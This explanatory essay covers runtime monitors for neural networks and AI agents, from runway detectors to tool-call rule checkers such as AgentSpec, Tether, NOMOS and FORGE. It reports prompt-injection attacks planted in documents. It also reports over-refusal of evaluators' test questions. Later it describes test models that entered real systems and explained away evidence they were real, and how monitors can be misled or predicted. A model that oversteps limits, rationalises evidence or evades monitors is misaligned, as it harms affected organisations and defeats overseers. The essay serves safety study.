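They tested the system on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. They counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. By this measure, 202 of every 1,000 images were wrong. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the number of errors a monitor would catch if it rejected the same number of images at random.

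| Monitor | Errors caught per 1,000 images | Correct results rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 46 | 159 | 41 |
| Familiarity | 41 | 150 | 39 |
| Internal | 40 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 82 |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors but rejected 41 percent of all images. Among the images they accepted, the network was wrong 17.7 percent of the time, compared with 20.2 percent without any monitor. Only the internal monitor was much better than chance.

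This comparison is a little unfair to the first monitor, which is meant to reject results outside the conditions the network was designed for, even correct ones. The familiarity monitor was deliberately simple, and the standard for a correct result was strict. An aircraft can tolerate losing some images, since the camera soon provides another. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that rejecting this many good results rules out use in safety-critical systems for now.

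They then corrupted the test images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. Faint random noise raised the number of errors to 319 per 1,000. The familiarity monitor caught them all, but it also rejected 679 of the 681 correct results. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 816 images, and the internal monitor caught only 47 of these errors, or 6 percent, compared with 20 percent on clean images. This was a common-cause failure: the internal monitor relies on the network's own internal values, so the noise that caused the network's errors also impaired the monitor.

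### Can the monitor be a network too?

A training program may be able to learn a rule for a monitor when nobody can write one down. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus (2020) trained a switch to decide when to hand control to a backup, and it consistently outperformed a switch designed by engineers. Safety depends on the learned switch unless a verified monitor can override it, in which case the switch can do no more harm than the primary controller could.

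In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that chooses among 15 neural networks for driving, each trained in different circumstances, such as heavy rain at noon. The monitor receives a short description of the situation, including the weather, the time of day and the distance to the car ahead. It estimates how likely each network is to break the safety rule, picks the best one, and switches to a slower backup controller if even that one seems too risky.

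The monitor estimates the probability of breaking the rule using logistic regression, a simple statistical formula. It multiplies each item in the description by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score s. The probability is then 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of −2 gives about 12 percent, so if the designers accept at most 10 percent, the monitor switches to the backup.

The monitor learned from 1,000 rounds of simulated driving, in which the learning program repeatedly tried the network and situation it was least certain about. The researchers tested it in 500 simulations. In the steering task, the car must not leave its lane for long. In the traffic task, it must also avoid collisions with cars and pedestrians. When the system averaged the 15 networks' commands, it broke the rule in more than half of the steering runs and almost 90 percent of the traffic runs. The monitor did considerably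 better even without the backup. With the backup and a 30 percent tolerance for unnecessary switches, it safely completed up to 80 percent of the steering runs and 70 percent of the traffic runs.

So the system still broke the rule in at least a fifth of the runs, even though it had a backup. In the simulations, the monitor also read the situation directly from the simulator's variables, whereas a real car would have to recognise rain and pedestrians with its sensors, perhaps using another neural network.

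Luque-Cerpa and colleagues prove that, in any situation, the network this monitor picks will be nearly as safe as the best one available. The bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to log T ÷ √T, where T is the number of training rounds, so going from 1,000 rounds to 100,000 makes it about six times smaller. The proof assumes that the logistic formula describes the true risks. The guarantee is also only relative to the best available network, so if all 15 networks drive badly in fog, the one the monitor picks will too.

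The researchers also tried a neural network as the monitor. The guarantee does not apply to it, and it generally did worse than the simple monitor with the same amount of training data. In one traffic test, a network trained on randomly chosen situations outperformed the simple monitor only at a setting where the network's false-alarm rate had reached about 47 percent, while the simple monitor's was still zero.

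### What statistical coverage promises

The F-16 throttle monitor gets its error margin from conformal prediction, the method behind Shojaei's recovery deadline. Beirami and Islam collected normal runs, measured how far the predicted airspeed was from the real airspeed, and set the margin so that it would contain 70 percent of such errors, a share called the coverage.

Coverage is an average over cases. If one flight in ten is foggy, a margin that held 75 percent of the time in clear weather and 25 percent in fog would still have 70 percent coverage overall. The promise also applies to one prediction at a time. The monitor looks six steps ahead, and if the misses were independent, six predictions in a row would all fall within the margin only about 12 percent of the time. Tightening the method helps less than one might hope. With 99 percent coverage, a one-minute run of 600 steps would still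 have about six misses. (A miss does not necessarily break the requirement, since the speed may be well inside its limits.)

Like Shojaei's deadline, the margin is valid only for cases similar to those used to set it, which here were normal flights. The 70 percent coverage guarantee therefore did not apply in the severe runs, where the monitor helped most. According to the paper, engineers can widen the margin to allow for moderate changes, but someone then has to estimate how large the changes will be. The 19 successes in 20 severe runs are encouraging experimental evidence, but they do not follow from the guarantee.

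A learned monitor that misses some errors also does not lower Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel bound on the probability of failure, because such a monitor is certainly imperfect. Engineers must instead measure how often the network and the monitor fail together. They cannot assume that the two fail independently, as the noisy runway images show.

### What the guidance accepts

He and Schumann (2024) write in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* that DO-178C covers only traditional flight software. They also describe the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2021 guidelines for machine learning. Under these guidelines, developers should define the conditions in which the system will operate, check that the training data is correctly labelled, and give a measurable guarantee of how well the network will perform on new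 data. They should judge whether this evidence, together with their explanation of how the system works, is sufficient. If it isn't, they should add something to reduce the remaining risk, such as a monitor. The monitor can make up for gaps in the evidence about the network, but developers still have to collect evidence.

ASTM F3269, the standard for monitors on unmanned aircraft, relies more on the monitor. It treats a learned component's output as untrustworthy even when the inputs are reliable. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explain the reasoning behind the standard's second edition. The Collins demonstration followed the first edition. According to Cofer, the FAA's agreement that such a monitor is sufficient was still a goal at that time, and developers could not yet rely on it.

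An extension of this design by He and Schumann adds a second network for the same taxiing task. One of their networks had a slight bias on one side of the centreline, and the other made large errors on the opposite side. The monitor uses whichever network performs better in the current situation and switches to a trusted backup if neither is good enough. Both networks remain untrusted. The monitor consists of explicit rules that engineers can inspect, although some of the numbers in those rules came from simulations of the networks.

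For cars, ISO 26262 requires a monitor to be sufficiently independent of the program it watches. A limit on steering commands can meet that condition, but a monitor that relies on the network to find pedestrians cannot. Two newer documents address this harder case. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards from a system that has no defect but is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Both call for an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, so a developer who relies on a detector of unfamiliar images would have to show how many dangerous errors it misses.

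## Does the same approach work for language models and AI agents?

A language model is a very large neural network that produces text, so it is a learned component, like the runway detector. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a request, such as an instruction to cancel a booking, and ordinary software around the model carries it out and returns the result. The model then uses the result to choose its next step. Every request to send an email, make a payment or delete a file passes through that software, so it is a convenient place for a monitor.

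| Part | In a machine | For a language model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog | Countdown that resets the computer | Limit on time, steps or spending |
| Runtime monitor | Comparison of the machine's state with a rule | Rule check on each tool call, or a second model that screens requests |
| Backup controller | Simple, verified program | Weaker model, or a person |
| Safe state | Reactor shut down | Refusal, or a paused task |

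A spending limit catches the same kind of fault as a basic watchdog. Suppose an agent keeps retrying a command that always fails, ten times a minute at 5 cents per attempt. Over a 60-hour weekend it would spend $1,800, but a $20 limit would stop it after 40 minutes. Nothing the agent does restores the budget, whereas a crashed program can accidentally restart a watchdog's countdown.

The drawback of a time limit is that it stops long jobs that are working properly as well as stuck ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an AI company's announcement of two new language models, describes a code change that Fable 5 finished in a day and that would have taken a team over two months. A tight time limit would have stopped Fable 5 before it finished.

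### A weaker model as the backup

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. The model is very good at finding weaknesses in software, which helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Separate AI systems called classifiers therefore screen requests. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead if a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model. The user gets a notice when this happens.

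The arrangement resembles Simplex, with Fable 5 as the primary controller and Opus 4.8 as the backup. However, a Simplex backup is simple and well verified. Opus 4.8 is neither, and is a reasonable backup only because it is less able to help with a serious attack. Simplex also switches controllers at the edge of a calculated recovery region, whereas a classifier has to estimate from the text how an answer might be used. No formula gives the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, so Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious.

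Anthropic's classifiers intervene in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Many of these interventions are probably false alarms, since Anthropic chose to send most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, a slightly weaker model. It could accept these false alarms because users with harmless questions still get good answers. In over 1,000 hours of testing, outside testers found no general way to evade the classifiers, though the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made some progress towards one in a short trial.

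The fallback inconveniences some people. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, programmers who build products on the model have to plan for refusals and retrying on another model.

The simplest safe state for a language model is "off". Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both models because of a US government export control directive, and every customer lost the service, including those doing harmless work. The company later used the same fallback for Fable 5.1. It says on its help pages that it is trying to reduce the false alarms.

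### One rule and one action

A rule about tool calls can be much more exact than a classifier. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response, which may be to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a set action or have the model reconsider. This one is for a household robot (the exclamation mark means "not"):

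```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

Suppose somebody tells the robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop.

1. The language model plans five steps: find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop, pour.
2. The first four steps do not match the trigger, so the robot carries them out.
3. Before the fifth step, the word "pour" triggers the rule. AgentSpec runs the check, a short function with a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants.
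4. The laptop is not on the list, so AgentSpec stops the robot.

The same rule lets the robot water a houseplant. The rule covered 96 of the 250 dangerous tasks in the test. Without rules, the robot completed up to 79 percent of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type. With all the rules, it completed no dangerous tasks, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Each check took about a millisecond, in tasks that lasted about ten seconds.

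The researchers also gave risky instructions to an agent that writes and runs code. In two types of task, the agent's code did not contain the intended defect. In the others, AgentSpec flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 percent. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, about one in six.

The researchers wrote those rules by hand. When they had a language model write rules instead, some were crude. Given the vague requirement not to pour liquids with unsafe results, the model wrote a rule that banned all pouring, which would also block harmless tasks such as watering houseplants.

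### Rules that follow the data

Some actions are dangerous only because of what happened earlier. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) give an example with two files in their paper on *Tether*, a system from Google and Google DeepMind. A company's inventory is labeled "sensitive" and a status report is labeled "public". The rule allows an agent to upload only public files.

| Command | Label of the report | Verdict |
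|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allowed |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Becomes sensitive | Allowed |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Denied |

The first and third commands are identical, so a monitor that looks at one command at a time must get one of them wrong.

It is often impossible to tell what a command will do by reading it, so Tether runs it on a disposable copy of the files, holds back any network traffic, and records what the program asks the operating system to do. If the rules allow all of it, Tether applies the changes to the real files and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both. The payment monitor with the audit log worked the same way.

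Tether cannot track how a program uses the data it reads. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing information from the first. This avoids missing leaks but causes false alarms. For example, a simple search through every file on the computer counts as reading the secret ones.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two standard collections. The monitor Tether stopped all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 percent. A language model used as a monitor stopped 91.6 percent of the attacks and blocked 9.7 percent of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave it Tether's rules in writing, it blocked only 3.5 percent of the harmless runs but caught slightly fewer attacks.

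The comparison somewhat favors Tether because it includes only runs in which Tether could model every action, and because the researchers had refined the rules using runs from the same collections. In 28 percent of the runs in one collection and 22 percent in the other, someone would have to judge what the agent's work meant. For example, no formal rule about files and networks would catch an agent that made a malicious change to code it was allowed to edit.

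Even a 4.7 percent false alarm rate may be too high for daily use. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for each real attack.

### What the rules do to useful work

Many tests of agents plant an instruction in a document or email that the agent reads for its task. The instruction tells the agent to do something else, such as send money to a stranger, and the agent may obey. Two other systems from 2026 check tool calls against rules to prevent this. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns a company's written policy into rules. FORGE, described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), traces each action back to the messages and documents that may have influenced it.

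| System and test | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, banking | 46.5% without, 0% with | 79.2% without, 70.8% with |
| FORGE, banking, travel and office work | 14.1% without, 0.9% with | 83.7% without, 62.5% with |

The banking test had only 16 harmless tasks, so the drop for NOMOS could be due to chance. But NOMOS failed one task because of its payment rule. It allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before, so it refused to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself.

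Rules can also make an agent more successful. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 74.7 to 81.5 percent. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a wrong change to a booking may make the task impossible to finish, but if the change is blocked, the agent can try again. The checks hardly slow the agent down, since FORGE typically takes less than a millisecond per decision and NOMOS only microseconds.

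Yu and colleagues also found that 37 percent of the rules a language model extracted from the airline's policy were defective. One required the agent to verify the customer's identity before using any tool, including the two tools that verify identity. A monitor that enforced this rule would have blocked every conversation at the start. NOMOS uses simple automatic checks to find such contradictions, then repairs or discards the rules. With the remaining rules, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent.

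### The four conditions

A payment to an unknown account is easy to detect because it is easy to define. Harm in text is much harder to define and detect. For example, a thief and someone repairing a flaw may use exactly the same words to ask how to exploit it.

Broad rules about actions distinguish attacks from harmless runs only moderately well. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules, such as requiring prior approval for a payment or deletion, to recorded runs. The rules flagged 70.1 percent of successful attacks and 29.3 percent of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97 percent of successful attacks but also 79 percent of harmless runs. Much of the problem was that the recordings rarely included approvals, so the monitor could only flag every action of a risky type.

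Time is less of a problem than it is for a car, because an agent can wait while the monitor checks a tool call, whereas a car keeps moving. But the check has to happen before the call, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, and reading the logs later doesn't prevent the harm. In the same study, the rules gave a warning before the harmful call in 52 percent of successful attacks, only at that call in 18 percent, and never in the remaining 30 percent.

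Stopping an agent is usually safe and loses little, since an unsent email can go out later. An agent halfway through moving a database is an exception, and running the move in a transaction or on a disposable copy helps.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet when the monitor is also a language model. Developers typically use one leading AI model to monitor another, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Two models trained on similar text may well share blind spots, as the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. A capable AI model may also predict how its monitor will behave, which a monitored program normally does not do. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, and the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood,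 according to its *Technical primer* (2026).

### A test environment that was not isolated

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models had entered real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside company had built all the tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The classifiers were off, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms, because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do.

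Because the testers believed the environment was isolated, they thought it was safe to switch off the classifiers, and they told the models that they were offline, which made real systems look like part of the exercise. This was a common-cause failure, since a single wrong setting undermined several layers of protection at once. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four cases. It also blames the models, which tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, although one stopped when it realised that they were.

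Anthropic examined three of the cases closely and checked which monitors would have caught them. Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious one, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. That design fails Koopman's malicious-component test, as does the oven whose monitor relies on the program to report whether the door is closed.

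In the fourth case, the model could not abort its task. A safe state existed, but the test gave the model no way to reach it. A time limit would not have singled out these runs either, because they lasted 10 to 34 hours and useful jobs can take that long.

Finding the cases also took a long time. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 records, missed one that had happened in January, and the company found it only in August. It then scanned 481 million records for signs of internet access and had a language model review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This search found no other cases as serious.

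A much cheaper monitor could have checked the assumption itself. A small program in the test environment could regularly try to contact a known outside address, and stop the test if it got an answer. It would not have to judge what the model was doing or why. Murphy's advice to test a watchdog at every start-up follows the same reasoning. (Some tests need the internet. In a separate incident at the UK institute, the testers had deliberately provided access, and a monitor there would need a list of permitted addresses.)

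### The verified gatekeeper

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a far more ambitious monitor. Their design has three parts besides the AI itself:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model.

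The verifier, when used as a gatekeeper, lets an action through only if the proof is valid. Nobody has to trust the AI, however complex it is. Certified control divides the work similarly in a car. Dalrymple and colleagues credit Eric Drexler with the idea of separating specification, problem-solving and checking. They count both runtime checks and proofs made in advance as forms of their approach.

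Now that AI can write the proofs, the work they require is a much weaker objection than it once was. The world model is a bigger obstacle. Engineers understand the physics of a power grid well enough to prove useful things about it. For medical advice, they would need a model of the human body and of what the patient will do after reading the answer. They could allow for what they don't know by making the model very conservative, but then the gatekeeper would reject nearly every answer.

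Monitors, like proofs, depend on a correct specification, which is hard to write. FORGE's guarantee, for example, assumes that the policy states what the user meant, and nobody has a formal definition of "harm" that covers everything people might ask a language model.

Supporters can reply that a gatekeeper need not cover everything. Developers could use the most capable AI only in settings that have been modeled well. That restriction seems sensible for a power grid, but it gives up much of what people want from a general-purpose AI.

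Small gatekeepers already exist for files and networks, whose rules are known because people designed them. Tether comes close to the proposal. Its developers proved that seven properties of its rules hold for permitted sequences of actions of any length, including that secret data never leaves the local network. The proofs do not cover the part that works out what a real command does, which the developers tested with randomly generated commands. Tether also relies on the operating system and on the software that runs Lean programs, and an AI agent had already found a memory error in the latter. It cannot yet follow data through databases or background processes, so it has to block them or leave them unmonitored.
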